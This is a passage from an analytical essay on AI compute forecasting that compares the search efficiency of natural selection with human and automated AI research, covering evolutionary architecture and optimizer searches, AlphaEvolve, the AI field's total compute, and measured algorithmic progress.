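Limits per generation mostly affect how long evolution takes. The computation a search requires depends on how much information it gains per trial, and the two accounts differ less on that measure. Hledík and colleagues note that in a genetic algorithm, the size of the population is also the number of designs the computer must evaluate. Because their bound is proportional to *N*, a bigger population can gain more information per generation, but not more per design evaluated. In the human example, the population gains at most 0.06 bits per life. In MacKay's model, where the fitter half breeds, the ceiling is two bits per animal, so a gain of 40 to 50 bits per generation needs at least 20 to 25 animals.

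Worden uses the speed limit to estimate how much design an animal brain can contain. Animals with complex brains have existed for over 500 million years, or about 100 million generations. If brains gained a tenth of a bit of design per generation, they contain at most 10 million bits, which is about 1.25 megabytes, or one six-hundredth of the genome's capacity. The human brain grew rapidly for only about the last 2 million years, or around 100,000 generations of 20 years, which would add 10,000 bits at the same rate. Worden concludes that the human brain is larger than those of other primates but has almost the same design.

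If this is right, the missing recipe is small, which is encouraging for AI developers. But the estimate depends on the one-bit limit, which the later bound weakens, and on the brain's share, which Worden chose only for illustration.

The estimate also shows how little information evolution gained from each life. The evolution anchor covers about 3 × 10^29 one-year animal lives, or 3 × 10^22 lives for each of the 10 million bits of brain design. A search that gained 0.06 bits per life would need about 17 lives per bit.

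The limits give the minimum number of trials that a design of a given size requires, but a difficult design can require far more. If a 40-bit design works only when every bit is right, even an efficient search needs about a trillion attempts to find it blindly. It would therefore be wrong to treat this gap of 21 orders of magnitude as the saving available to researchers. Nobody knows how much of brain design is difficult in this way.

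### What a gradient adds

Evolutionary algorithms learn from a score, which is a single number for each design tested. Gradient descent gets much more from each test. Imagine a network with *n* parameters and an error that the developer wants to reduce. With only scores available, the direct way to find out which changes would help is to nudge one parameter at a time:

**slope for one parameter = (error after the nudge − error before) ÷ size of the nudge**

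Doing this for all *n* parameters takes *n* + 1 evaluations. Together, the *n* slopes form the gradient, which gives the direction in which the error changes fastest.

Backpropagation calculates the same slopes together. The computer runs the network forwards and stores the intermediate results. It then works backwards from the error, using each step's contribution to the error to calculate the contribution of the step before. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so calculating all the slopes takes about as much as three forward passes, however many parameters there are. For a network with a billion parameters, nudging each one separately would take about 300 million times as much computation.

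Changing all the parameters at random, as a mutation might, has the same problem. In a space with many dimensions, almost every random direction is nearly at right angles to the best one. If the error curves equally in all directions, the best possible step along a random direction gives on average only 1/*n* of the improvement of a gradient step. A search could estimate the gradient by averaging the results of many random changes, but it would again need on the order of *n* of them, and running them in parallel would save time but not computation.

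The disadvantage is smaller if the error depends on far fewer than *n* combinations of parameters. Suppose a network has a billion parameters but only 1,000 combinations of them affect the error noticeably. Most of a random change then has little effect on the error, so the search can take larger steps, as if it were working in 1,000 dimensions. It needs on the order of 1,000 evaluations per gradient step instead of a billion. The number of combinations that matter is called the *effective dimension*. It is likely to be low when a trained network already has most of the abilities it needs and requires only a small adjustment. There is less reason to expect a low effective dimension when a network starts from random parameters and has to learn everything.

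Sexual evolution is also less blind than a search that tries one mutation after another. In MacKay's model, each generation shifts every position in the genome slightly towards its better setting, much like a gradient step. This resemblance depends on the same assumption that each position affects fitness separately.

For compute forecasts, the main limitation is that gradients mostly help with the inner loop. A developer can calculate how a small change to each parameter would affect a network's error, but can't do the same for the choice between two architectures, because that choice can't be varied in small steps. Like natural selection, researchers choosing a learning algorithm usually have to rely on scores from finished training runs, though they can also use whatever they understand about why a run went well. Backpropagation's enormous reduction in compute applies to the search for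 a learner only if training itself does some of that search, as it does when a network learns how to learn. Even then, the gradient can't be calculated directly for some tasks. If a model acts in the real world for a month and then succeeds or fails, the computer can't work backwards through the world and has to estimate the gradient from many attempts.

### Where evolution has the advantage

Natural selection has some advantages that a programmer has to recreate or do without. One is that it tests organisms in the physical world, which contains weather, disease, rivals and everything else that affects survival, including things no engineer would think to simulate. A test made by people contains only what they put into it, so a design may do well on the test and badly elsewhere. Researchers' tests take less compute and are less noisy, but part of that saving comes from being less accurate.

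Evolution also ran all its trials in parallel. This doesn't reduce the total computation, but it matters to a developer with a deadline. If a full training run takes three months on all the available machines, the developer can finish only 40 runs in ten years, no matter how much they learn from each one.

The most fundamental advantage may lie in the genome itself. Eric Baum, a computer scientist whom Shulman and Bostrom cite, estimated very roughly that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have lived on Earth, and argued that this is far too few for evolution to have searched the possible genomes by brute force. Each doubling of the number of random guesses adds only one bit to the size of the design they can find, so 10^40 guesses could find a design of only about 133 bits. Evolution found much larger designs, so small changes must have led to improvements far more often than they would in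 a randomly chosen space of designs.

Part of the explanation is that genomes have evolved to make useful variation more likely, a property biologists call *evolvability*. The genetic code assigns similar DNA sequences to chemically similar amino acids, so many single-letter mutations do little damage. Genes that control development can switch whole structures on or off, and a mutation can repeat or move a body part that has already evolved. Growing tissues also adjust to each other. If a mutation lengthens a leg, the muscles, nerves and blood vessels grow to fit without a separate mutation for each. This makes the separate-effects assumption in MacKay's model less absurd than Worden suggests, although it doesn't make the assumption true.

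An engineer who writes an evolutionary algorithm has to choose how a string of numbers turns into a design, and if the choice is poor, nearly every mutation will be useless. Natural selection had been improving its own encoding since long before the first neuron, and the evolution anchor omits that earlier improvement. If evolution's success depended heavily on its encoding, an engineer who started with a clumsy one might need more than 10^41 FLOP, even after removing all the obvious waste.

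Programming languages, software libraries and standard network components also make it easy for researchers to express designs that have a good chance of working. The success of gradient descent depends on how a network is encoded too, and much of the progress in architectures has consisted of finding networks that it can train well. These tools took a lot of work to develop, but a new project can use most of them without repeating that work. No one knows how they compare with the genome as a starting point for finding minds.

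### Finding a design quickly and finding a good one

Comparing human technology with nature might seem a more direct test of whether people search better than evolution. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised on Cotra's report, compared the manufacturing costs of human products and their natural counterparts, and Cotra used this comparison for the lifetime anchor. The human products cost three to five orders of magnitude more to make, and they tended to use one to three orders of magnitude more energy. Cotra treated energy use as roughly analogous to the computation a finished model performs each second, and manufacturing as closer to training.

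The comparison is biased because it includes only things that nature makes. Yudkowsky points out that nobody can build a self-replicating machine the size of a butterfly, but that evolution never produced steel, rockets or nuclear power plants, and produced a freely rotating wheel only three times. Comparing manufacturing costs is especially hard on people because living things grow from cheap materials without a factory. A product can be expensive because engineers can't make it grow, even if the rest of its design is good.

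More importantly, like the comparison between cameras and eyes, it measures the quality of the designs, not the speed of the search. An engineer whose design comes within a factor of a thousand of nature's after a few hundred attempts has searched very efficiently, even though the design is still worse.

Compute forecasts need to account for both the number of trials and the computation each trial takes. Finding a design quickly reduces the number of trials, but settling for an inefficient design increases the computation per trial. If researchers needed a trillionth as many trials as evolution, but each trial took 10,000 times as much computation because their learner was cruder than an animal's brain, they would save eight orders of magnitude of computation instead of twelve.

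## How well does evolutionary search work on computers?

Computer scientists have used evolutionary algorithms to develop neural networks for decades, but until about 2018 the results were worse than human designs. Automated searches have since beaten human designs on several tasks. But in every case people chose the search space, the starting point and the score, and those choices often accounted for much of the success.

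### Searching for architectures

In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016) trained one network, the controller, to design others. The controller writes a list of settings for each layer, and a computer builds that network and trains it on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. The network's accuracy on pictures held back from training is the controller's reward, which makes it more likely to write similar designs.

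The controller tried 12,800 networks, using 800 graphics processors (GPUs) at once. According to the survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2018), this took three to four weeks, or roughly 17,000 to 22,000 GPU-days. The best network got 3.65 per cent of the test pictures wrong, about the same as two versions of DenseNet, a human design, which got 3.74 and 3.46 per cent wrong. Zoph and Le also helped by listing the allowed filter sizes and taking their training settings from the DenseNet researchers. After the search, they widened every layer by hand, which cut the error from 4.47 to 3.65 per cent.

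They also searched for a new component for language models. It reached a perplexity of 62.4 on a standard test, against 66.0 for the best earlier model. (Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, so lower is better.) By 2019, researchers using better training methods had reduced the perplexity of the LSTM, a human design from 1997, to 57.3 with fewer than half as many parameters.

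Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018), in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, compared evolution with reinforcement learning and random search under identical conditions. Each method could train 20,000 small networks, which took 450 GPUs about seven days, and the researchers ran each method five times. Their evolutionary algorithm kept a population of 100 networks and repeated four steps:

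1. Pick 25 networks at random and copy the most accurate one.
2. Change one operation or one connection in the copy at random.
3. Train the copy and measure its accuracy.
4. Add it to the population and remove the oldest network.

Removing the oldest network instead of the worst reduces the effect of luck. Training is noisy, so a network that did well by chance could otherwise stay in the population for the whole experiment and produce many offspring. With a fixed lifespan, a design survives only if it does well again each time a descendant inherits it.

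Evolution got halfway to its final accuracy in roughly half the time reinforcement learning took. The two methods reached about the same final accuracy, and both beat random search. The best evolved design, AmoebaNet-A, was the first to beat human designs on ImageNet, a much larger picture collection. It classified 82.8 per cent of the pictures correctly, compared with 81.5 per cent for the best human design in the comparison, and needed about a quarter fewer operations per picture.

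The evolved network was an improvement, but this comparison leaves out the search's 3,150 GPU-days and whatever computation people used to develop the human designs. The search space was also narrow. Earlier researchers had decided that the network should be a stack of repeated modules built from standard parts, so evolution only had to arrange five pairs of operations in each of two kinds of module.

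### Cheaper searches and a random baseline

The cost of these searches fell very quickly. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, collected results on CIFAR-10 and added two random searches of their own:

| Network or method | How it searches | Parameters | Test error | Search cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyramidNet | Human design | 26 million | 2.31% | Not counted |
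| NASNet-A | Reinforcement learning | 3.3 million | 2.65% | 2,000 GPU-days |
| AmoebaNet-B | Evolution | 2.8 million | 2.55% | 3,150 GPU-days |
| DARTS | Gradient descent | 3.3 million | 2.76% | 5 GPU-days |
| Random search, stopping weak candidates early | Random | 2.2 million | 3.03% | 9 GPU-days |
| Random search, shared weights | Random | 4.3 million | 2.85% | 9.7 GPU-days |

(PyramidNet's figure is its best result and the others are averages. The GPUs also differed, so the costs are only roughly comparable.)

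DARTS needed about 600 times less computation than AmoebaNet-B and was only 0.2 percentage points less accurate. Much of the saving came from weight sharing, in which one large network contains all the candidates, which avoids training each one from scratch. DARTS also replaces the choice between two operations with a weighted mixture of both, which gradient descent can adjust in small steps.

People thought of these shortcuts, so the drop in compute is evidence that researchers can cut the compute an outer loop needs by nearly three orders of magnitude within a few years, at least when they have already confined the loop to a small space.

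On the language test, random search with shared weights reached a perplexity of 55.5, slightly better than DARTS at 55.7, although a repeat with different random numbers gave 56.5. A human design did better than both, at 54.4. Li and Talwalkar concluded that the gap between specialised methods and simple ones was much smaller than earlier papers had suggested. They also found that none of the 12 papers on new search methods at three leading conferences since 2018 had supplied everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

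Random search can compete only where good designs are common. If a few hundred random picks include an excellent network, the people who chose which designs were possible had already done most of the searching. Success among those designs is little evidence of how well evolution would work without their choices.

### Starting with empty programs

In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) removed as much of this help as they could. They evolved whole learning algorithms. Each was a program with one part to set up the memory, one to make a prediction and one to learn from the correct answer. The programs started out empty, and their instructions came from a list of 65 mathematical operations of roughly high-school level, with no ready-made network layers or derivatives.

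Good programs are extremely rare in this space. The researchers measured this by generating random programs for simple tasks, using only the necessary operations and fixing each program's length to that of a known solution. When the task was to fit a straight-line relationship, one program in 10^7 beat the standard human method, and evolution found such programs about five times as often as random search. On harder tasks, good programs were as rare as one in 10^12, and evolution's advantage grew. Random search found no good programs on tasks that needed a curved relationship.

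In a well-known result, an evolutionary search rediscovered backpropagation and used it to train a two-layer network. But the researchers had limited the search to operations that such networks use, and the training data came from other two-layer networks, so they knew a good solution existed.

A larger experiment used the full list of operations and tasks based on real pictures, and ran 10,000 processes for five days. The software could check 2,000 to 10,000 programs per second on each processor core, so the experiment would have checked about 10^13 programs at that speed. The best program told pairs of picture categories apart with 84.06 per cent accuracy, compared with 82.22 per cent for a two-layer network designed by people. The researchers spent as much computation tuning the human design as they did discovering and tuning the evolved one, which makes the comparison fairer than most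 in this field.

The human design used for comparison was weak, though, because the search space couldn't express convolutions, the standard way to process images, and programs could look at only one example at a time. Evolution rediscovered several known techniques, such as adding noise to the data and averaging the weights. Getting that far without a human design to build on took roughly 10^13 tiny trials.

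### Starting with the Transformer

Other searches started from the best human design available. In *The Evolved Transformer* (So, Liang and Le, 2019), the researchers filled the first population with copies of the transformer. Google's *Applying AutoML to Transformer Architectures* (2019) explains that this keeps the search in a region already known to be strong. The space contained about 7 × 10^115 designs, and the researchers used 200 TPUs (Google's AI chips) to explore it.

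The search scored each candidate on how well it translated English into German. Because So and colleagues could not find a smaller task that predicted this score well, they trained each candidate briefly and continued only if it did better than average. The winner matched the performance of a large transformer while using 37.6 per cent fewer parameters.

That search could have been far cheaper. *Memory-Efficient Differentiable Transformer Architecture Search* (2021) puts its cost at up to $150,000 and describes a gradient-based search that cost about $1,250 and produced slightly better results in three runs out of four.

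### What one search cost and what it saved

*Primer* (So et al., 2021) gives enough detail to compare the compute a search used with its benefit. Each candidate was a program for one block of a language model, made of basic operations such as adding, squaring and multiplying matrices. The score was perplexity after a fixed amount of training time, so a slower design could win if it learned enough extra from each step. The search again started with the transformer, which was necessary because 78 per cent of random programs of the same length broke down within five minutes of training.

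The researchers wanted the best design for a full day's training on one TPUv2 chip. Training 25,000 candidates for a day each would have taken 600,000 chip-hours. They reduced this in two ways:

- An ordinary transformer gets most of the way to its final quality in seven hours, so they used seven hours of training instead of 24. This cut the cost by a factor of 3.4.
- They stopped the worse half of the candidates at each of four checkpoints. This cut it by a further factor of about 6.2.

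Each candidate then took about 1.13 hours on average, or 28,000 chip-hours for all 25,000. Retraining the best 100 for a full day added 2,400, bringing the total to about 31,000 TPUv2-hours. The benefits are measured in hours on the newer TPUv3. If one TPUv3-hour is worth about 2.5 TPUv2-hours, the search used the equivalent of 12,000 TPUv3-hours.

The researchers then trained the winner, Primer, at 537 million parameters. They compared it with T5, an existing transformer, and with a version of T5 that included three later improvements:

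| Comparison | Existing design | Primer | Saved per run | Runs needed to repay the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching the original T5's final quality | 15,700 hours | 3,800 hours | 11,900 hours | 1 |
| The same quality, against the improved T5 | 4,600 hours | 3,800 hours | 800 hours | 15 |
| Matching the improved T5's final quality | 16,500 hours | 8,300 hours | 8,200 hours | 1.5 |

The headline saving was a factor of 4.2, but most of it disappears when Primer is compared with the improved T5 at the same quality. Training a baseline for longer than necessary can inflate such comparisons, as So and colleagues warn. Even so, a company that trains large models would have saved more computation than the search used. At 1.9 billion parameters, Primer needed only a third of the computation to match an ordinary transformer that had used about 72,000 hours on the still newer TPUv4. The saving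 from that single run exceeded the computation used in the whole search.

People might have found the same improvements with less computation, but nobody has tested this. Most of the gain came from two small changes, squaring the output of a standard function in the network and mixing in information from neighbouring words. A researcher who tried 100 such ideas for a day each would use 2,400 TPUv2-hours, about a thirteenth of the search's total. That would be a search efficiency gain of 13 if both changes were among the 100, but there would be no gain if finding them took 1,300 ideas. Nobody recorded how much computation people had used to find the improvements in the stronger T5 either.

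The human and automated contributions are hard to separate. After the search, So and colleagues removed most of what evolution had added, including pointless steps such as multiplying by −1.12, and the version with only the two main changes worked about as well as the full one. One of the three improvements in the stronger "human" baseline used Swish, a function found by an automated search. That baseline also beat the Evolved Transformer on Primer's search task, reaching the ordinary transformer's quality 1.33 times as fast, compared with 1.23 times for the Evolved Transformer.

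### Searching for learning rules

A learning algorithm is closer to what forecasters think evolution had to find than an architecture is. In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) searched for a better optimizer, the part of training that turns gradients into changes to the parameters. They started with AdamW, the standard human-made optimizer, and used evolutionary search to add, delete or alter one line of its code at a time.

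The researchers tested two million random programs, and the best was still clearly worse than AdamW. Evolutionary search beat both random search and a search that only tuned AdamW's numerical settings, even though each of these had four times as much computation. Evolution had therefore found a better rule, which tuning AdamW would not have produced.

The search took about 3,000 TPUv2-days, more than twice the compute of Primer's search. It would have taken far more without a record of programs already tested, because about 89 per cent of new candidates were equivalent to earlier ones, though written differently. Each test took at most 20 minutes on one chip, while the jobs the optimizer was meant for could be more than 10,000 times larger.

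Because of this difference in size, a program's score on the small tasks often kept rising after its performance on larger ones had started to fall. In half of 50 searches, this happened early. The researchers had to use a series of larger tests to pick programs that would still work at full size. They then simplified the winning program, removing an arcsine and a hyperbolic cosine, to produce the final version, called Lion.

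Lion needed as little as a fifth of the computation that competing optimizers used to train image classifiers, and as little as half for language models. On some large language and image-text datasets, its advantage over AdamW was not statistically significant. Google used Lion in its system for predicting clicks on search ads. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimizers, still treats as an open question whether rules discovered on small tasks will work for training the largest language models.

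The strongest recent result is a rule for reinforcement learning. Oh, Farquhar and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, trained a population of agents in many environments and used their combined experience to improve the rule by which they all learned. The discovered rule beat every human-designed rule on the usual test in this field, a set of 57 Atari video games. It scored 13.86, where a human player scores 1, according to *Paper Notes: Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a summary of the article. The rule also worked in games that were not used to discover it, and a second version, discovered with a wider range of environments, was stronger.

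The rule teaches agents to predict things that no researcher had specified, such as how uncertain their own choices will soon be. People still supplied the environments, the rewards and the general form of the rule. Because the rule was itself a neural network, the researchers could improve it in the outer loop with gradients rather than evolution. This result is the clearest sign so far that a computer can discover a learning algorithm better than those designed by humans, but it supports the kind of search that Cotra called meta-learning more than evolution.

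It is harder to tell which automated method is best. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points to a severe lack of comparisons between these methods.

### Evolving the parameters of a large model

Evolution strategies are a family of evolutionary algorithms that change a network's parameters directly. The computer makes many copies of a model, adds small random changes to every parameter in each copy and scores the copies on a task. It then moves the original towards the changes that scored well. This needs no backpropagation, but researchers widely believed it could not work on models with billions of parameters.

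Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, showed that evolutionary search can train language models by adjusting all of their billions of parameters. They presented the method as an alternative to reinforcement learning for the last stage of training.

A low effective dimension may explain the result, since gradient descent on human-written text had already given these models most of the abilities they needed. The experiment therefore shows that evolution can adjust a capable network, but not whether it could produce one from random parameters. Evolution also acted only in the inner loop, since the architecture and the learning algorithm stayed the same.

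### Engineers' evolution and nature's

None of these experiments reran natural selection, even on a small scale. The algorithms borrow variation and selection from biology, but engineers removed much of the waste, and the researchers measured some of the savings:

- Early stopping and shorter training made Primer's search 21 times cheaper.
- Recognising duplicates made Lion's search about 10 times cheaper.
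- Early stopping and recognising duplicates together let AutoML-Zero check programs about 20 times as fast.

Each saves one order of magnitude or a little more. These savings are relative to a simple evolutionary algorithm, which was already far less wasteful than nature, so they don't give the total saving over natural selection.

The inner loop differs too, because in most of these searches each candidate learned by gradient descent, which people had invented. Evolution only had to find a better architecture or update rule for a learner that already worked, whereas natural selection had to produce the learner as well. AutoML-Zero had the task closest to that, and it only rediscovered methods that people already knew.

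These searches also used far less compute than Cotra's evolution anchor of 10^41 FLOP. A TPUv2 chip performs at most about 4.5 × 10^13 FLOP/s, so Primer's search took no more than 5 × 10^21 FLOP and Lion's about 10^22. A forecaster who used these results to estimate evolution's efficiency would have to assume that a pattern seen in small improvements to human designs continues for another nineteen orders of magnitude.

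The experiments also don't measure how efficiently human researchers find good designs. "Beat the human design" nearly always means that the evolved design performed better after both designs got the same amount of training. A direct comparison would give researchers and an evolutionary algorithm the same starting point and the same compute for experiments, and compare the designs they found.

### When a language model proposes the changes

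The newest systems use a language model to change programs, rather than changing them at random. One example is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025 and which keeps a population of computer programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes its two main parts. The generator, a language model, rewrites parts of promising programs. The evaluator, usually written by the user, runs each new program and scores it. High-scoring programs go back into the population, and the cycle repeats.

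Evolutionary search has produced new mathematical constructions and practical improvements. The survey *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists data-centre scheduling, faster code for multiplying matrices and computer circuit design among the method's uses. Some of these reduce the computation AI requires.

Other groups soon built their own versions, including OpenEvolve, CodeEvolve and EvoX, all cited in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026). *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that its system, using language models that anyone can download, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. With the same budget as two other open systems, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, it did better on six of nine problems. None of these comparisons includes human programmers with the same computing budget.

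People still set up each search. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the system to calculations on encrypted data, a programmer first supplies expert instructions, working code and the evaluator. Writing a good evaluator can be the hardest part. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that experts spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions. They discovered many of the constraints only after seeing early results.

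The approach also depends on tests that a computer can run quickly. A computer can quickly check how fast a program runs or whether a mathematical construction has the right properties. But testing whether a new learning algorithm would lead to human-level intelligence might take a full training run for every candidate.

AlphaEvolve belongs on both sides of a comparison between researchers and evolution. It maintains a population of programs and selects among them, as evolutionary search does, but a model trained on an enormous amount of human code and mathematics proposes the changes. The model can therefore suggest known techniques, avoid obvious mistakes and change several lines together for a reason, which are the advantages people were supposed to have over natural selection. If such a system finds a good program after a thousand attempts when random changes would have needed a billion,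 much of that millionfold reduction may come from what people had already learned, so it doesn't measure how efficient evolution is.

The usual compute figures also exclude the language model's training. Training GPT-4 took about 4,000 times the upper limit for Primer's whole search. Developers can spread that compute over everything else the model does, but natural selection had no language model to guide it. A forecaster who counts only the attempts will therefore greatly underestimate the compute the search needs.

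An experimenter could measure part of the language model's contribution by running the same search twice, with the same starting program and evaluator, once with random edits and once with the model's. Comparing the number of attempts each run needed would show how many the model's suggestions saved, but not how much of that saving came from reasoning about the problem and how much from remembering published solutions.

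## What does the record of AI progress show, and how much was borrowed from humans?

The history of AI provides more direct evidence about human research than automated searches do. If researchers were no better than natural selection at finding good designs, today's systems should be about as capable as the animals evolution had produced after the same amount of computation. They are far more capable than that, at least at some tasks. It is harder to tell how much of this is due to research, because the systems learned much of what they know from people.

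### One StarCraft program against all animals

Cotra's AlphaStar argument is the best-known version of this test. Her report estimates the computation of all the animals alive at one time as 3 × 10^24 FLOP/s in this argument and 10^25 FLOP/s in deriving the evolution anchor. At either rate, the animals would perform the 10^23 FLOP used to train AlphaStar in less than a twentieth of a second. By that comparison, AlphaStar should have been less capable than a jellyfish, but Oriol Vinyals and colleagues reported in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019) that it played better than 99.8 per cent of ranked human players.

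The comparison only makes sense for total computation, because natural selection achieves nothing in a twentieth of a second. It also compares different abilities, since a jellyfish can swim, feed and reproduce in the open sea and AlphaStar can do none of that. Cotra's broader version of the argument partly avoids this problem by using object recognition and control of movement, which natural selection strongly favoured in animals. Machine learning had made substantial progress on both with vastly less computation than evolution used.

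A more serious problem is that the 10^23 FLOP figure covers only AlphaStar's own training. It leaves out failed versions and decades of experiments behind the network components DeepMind used. A sceptic could say that researchers had already done an enormous search and that Cotra counted only the last step. Answering this objection requires counting the compute used for the failed versions and earlier experiments too.

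### A ceiling on the field's computation

Nobody has a record of every AI experiment, but the number of AI chips in the world limits how much computation the field can have done. Analysts express the total in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could perform the same number of operations per second. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives the H100's top speed as 1,979 trillion operations per second, using numbers with eight bits of precision. Over a year, that comes to:

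**1.98 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 3.15 × 10^7 seconds = 6.2 × 10^22 FLOP**

According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, three times as many as a year earlier. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* puts the latest annual growth in computing capacity at 2.6 times. At that rate, the stock would reach about 52 million by the end of 2026. For the years before 2024, the table uses the average growth of 3.3 times a year from Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*.

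| Year | H100-equivalents at the end of the year | FLOP if all of them ran at top speed all year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 52 million | 3.2 × 10^30 |
| 2025 | 20 million | 1.2 × 10^30 |
| 2024 | 6.7 million | 4 × 10^29 |
| 2023 | 2 million | 1.2 × 10^29 |
| All earlier years | 0.9 million, added together | 6 × 10^28 |
| Total | | 5 × 10^30 |

This total is too high because it counts chips sold in December as if they had been running since January, and it assumes chips are always computing, even though they spend much of their time idle or waiting for data. At the end of 2025, perhaps 4 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were not yet running.

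In the other direction, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* undercounts the total because it covers only the five largest designers of specialised chips, and only since 2022. The missing chips add relatively little, because those five designers account for the large majority of capacity and growth has been so fast that the last two years make up most of the cumulative total. Doubling the figure to allow for everything else gives a ceiling of about 10^31 FLOP for all the computation the AI field has ever done.

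This 10^31 FLOP is a ten-billionth of the evolution anchor's 10^41 FLOP. The worms in Cotra's estimate would perform that much computation in about twelve days. Most of the 10^31 FLOP also wasn't used to find better designs. Epoch AI estimates that the five AI developers with the most computing power used less than half of the world's running AI chips at the end of 2025. Much of the rest went to tasks like choosing which posts and advertisements people see, and the developers use many of their own chips to answer customers' questions.

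The gap remains large even if AI has so far matched only the early stages of evolution, which would make 10^41 the wrong number to compare it with. Cotra's count grows steadily with time, so the first 1 per cent of animal evolution, about six million years, comes to 2 × 10^39 FLOP, still 200 million times the ceiling for AI. The more detailed neuron models that Shulman and Bostrom considered would widen the gap.

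### What the computation produced

As of late 2026, AI systems can do many things that no animal except humans can. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that a quarter of the mathematics preprints posted in August 2026 acknowledged using AI, up from 4 per cent in April, and that 6 per cent credited it with a substantial contribution to the research. American adults correctly identify images made by recent models only 54 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing.

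Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test of GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download. Software companies often publish the code for a security fix before it reaches users. The model used such fixes to work out how to attack six recent versions of Firefox, without human help and at about $1,000 each. The strongest public models are more capable. Claude Fable 5.2, released by Anthropic in November, has the highest score yet on Epoch's index of general capability, which combines many tests.

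The largest training runs are three or four orders of magnitude bigger than AlphaStar's, but this hardly changes Cotra's comparison. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which equals 50 seconds of evolutionary computation at the higher of Cotra's two rates.

The hypothesis that people search only as well as natural selection is therefore very hard to defend for abilities that AI already has, but it could still be true of those AI lacks. If evolution used most of its computation to find a very efficient way of learning, and AI developers have succeeded without finding one, the most compute-intensive part of the search may still lie ahead.

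### How fast algorithms have improved

Researchers have quite carefully measured algorithmic progress, the fall in the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, then at OpenAI, made an influential early estimate in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* in 2020. They measured how much computation later networks needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, which won a well-known image recognition contest in 2012. By 2019 the best one needed 44 times less. The requirement had halved about every 16 months, faster than chips were getting cheaper.

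In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues did the same for language in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They fitted a statistical model to more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At the eight-month rate, the computation needed falls by a factor of 2.8 a year.

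In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which inventions produced an estimated 22,000-fold algorithmic gain between 2012 and 2023. They tested important improvements by removing them from small models. These improvements explained a factor of less than ten. Others they found in the literature added less than another factor of ten, leaving most of the gain unexplained.

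The explanation was mostly scale. When Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and the older LSTM networks at several sizes, the transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computation. As a made-up example, suppose a new design needs a third as much computation as an old one in a run of 10^17 FLOP, and its advantage doubles each time the run gets ten times larger. In a run of 10^24 FLOP, the advantage would be 3 × 2^7, or 384. Experiments on small models alone would therefore greatly understate the gain to a company training a large one.

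Gundlach and colleagues took scale into account and could explain a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the switch to transformers. They concluded that progress for small models had been much slower than people thought. This matters for estimating how well researchers search, because much of the measured gain came from a few inventions whose value depended on companies buying more chips, rather than from a steady flow of ideas that would have helped at any scale.

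Later estimates don't point to a slowdown. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, another 2025 paper by Ho and colleagues, put many different tests on one scale and found somewhat faster algorithmic gains than earlier work, though the results were broadly consistent. Bogaart and colleagues report that scores on Epoch's index have risen faster since late 2024, when developers began training models to reason at length, but this rise includes the effect of extra computation. Prices have fallen faster than any of these rates. Epoch AI reports that the price of running a language model at a fixed level of performance drops by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the level. However, this is the price of using a model after it has been trained, and the drop also reflects better chips and smaller models that learned from larger ones.

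### Why this is not a lead over evolution

It is tempting to treat these rates as a measure of how much better researchers are than natural selection. They compare new AI methods with old ones, though, and evolution appears nowhere in the calculation. For a particular ability, the comparison a forecaster wants has two parts:

**advantage over evolution = (evolution's computation ÷ computation with 2012 methods) × (computation with 2012 methods ÷ computation with today's methods)**

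Studies of algorithmic progress estimate only the right-hand part. If the methods of 2012 were a billion times more efficient than evolution, a further 22,000-fold gain brings the total advantage over evolution to 2 × 10^13, but if they were a billion times less efficient, researchers are still behind. Estimating the left-hand part would require knowing how much computation evolution used for an ability like recognising objects, separately from everything else animals' brains were doing.

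The rates also don't include the effort of finding the improvements. A 44-fold reduction in the compute needed for each training run would count the same whether researchers found it after a hundred experiments or a hundred billion. Comparing their search with evolution's also requires knowing the experiment compute, the computation they used to try out ideas.

Some of what counts as algorithmic progress comes from better training data rather than better algorithms. Developers have become better at choosing training text, and many now train smaller models on the output of larger ones. Both changes reduce the computation needed to reach a given score and get more out of material that originally came from people.

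### Learning from evolved minds

The most important objection to the argument from AI's record is that developers did not start from nothing. Language models learn from text written by people whose brains evolved. That text contains facts, arguments and plans, and traces of abilities that took evolution a very long time to produce, such as guessing what another person knows. A model that learns to predict this text may be copying the results of evolution's search. If so, the small amount of compute used to train it is not evidence that developers searched efficiently.

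Cotra's own example, AlphaStar, has this weakness because it began by imitating recorded human games and only then improved by playing against versions of itself. A version that Vinyals and colleagues trained without the human games played far worse.

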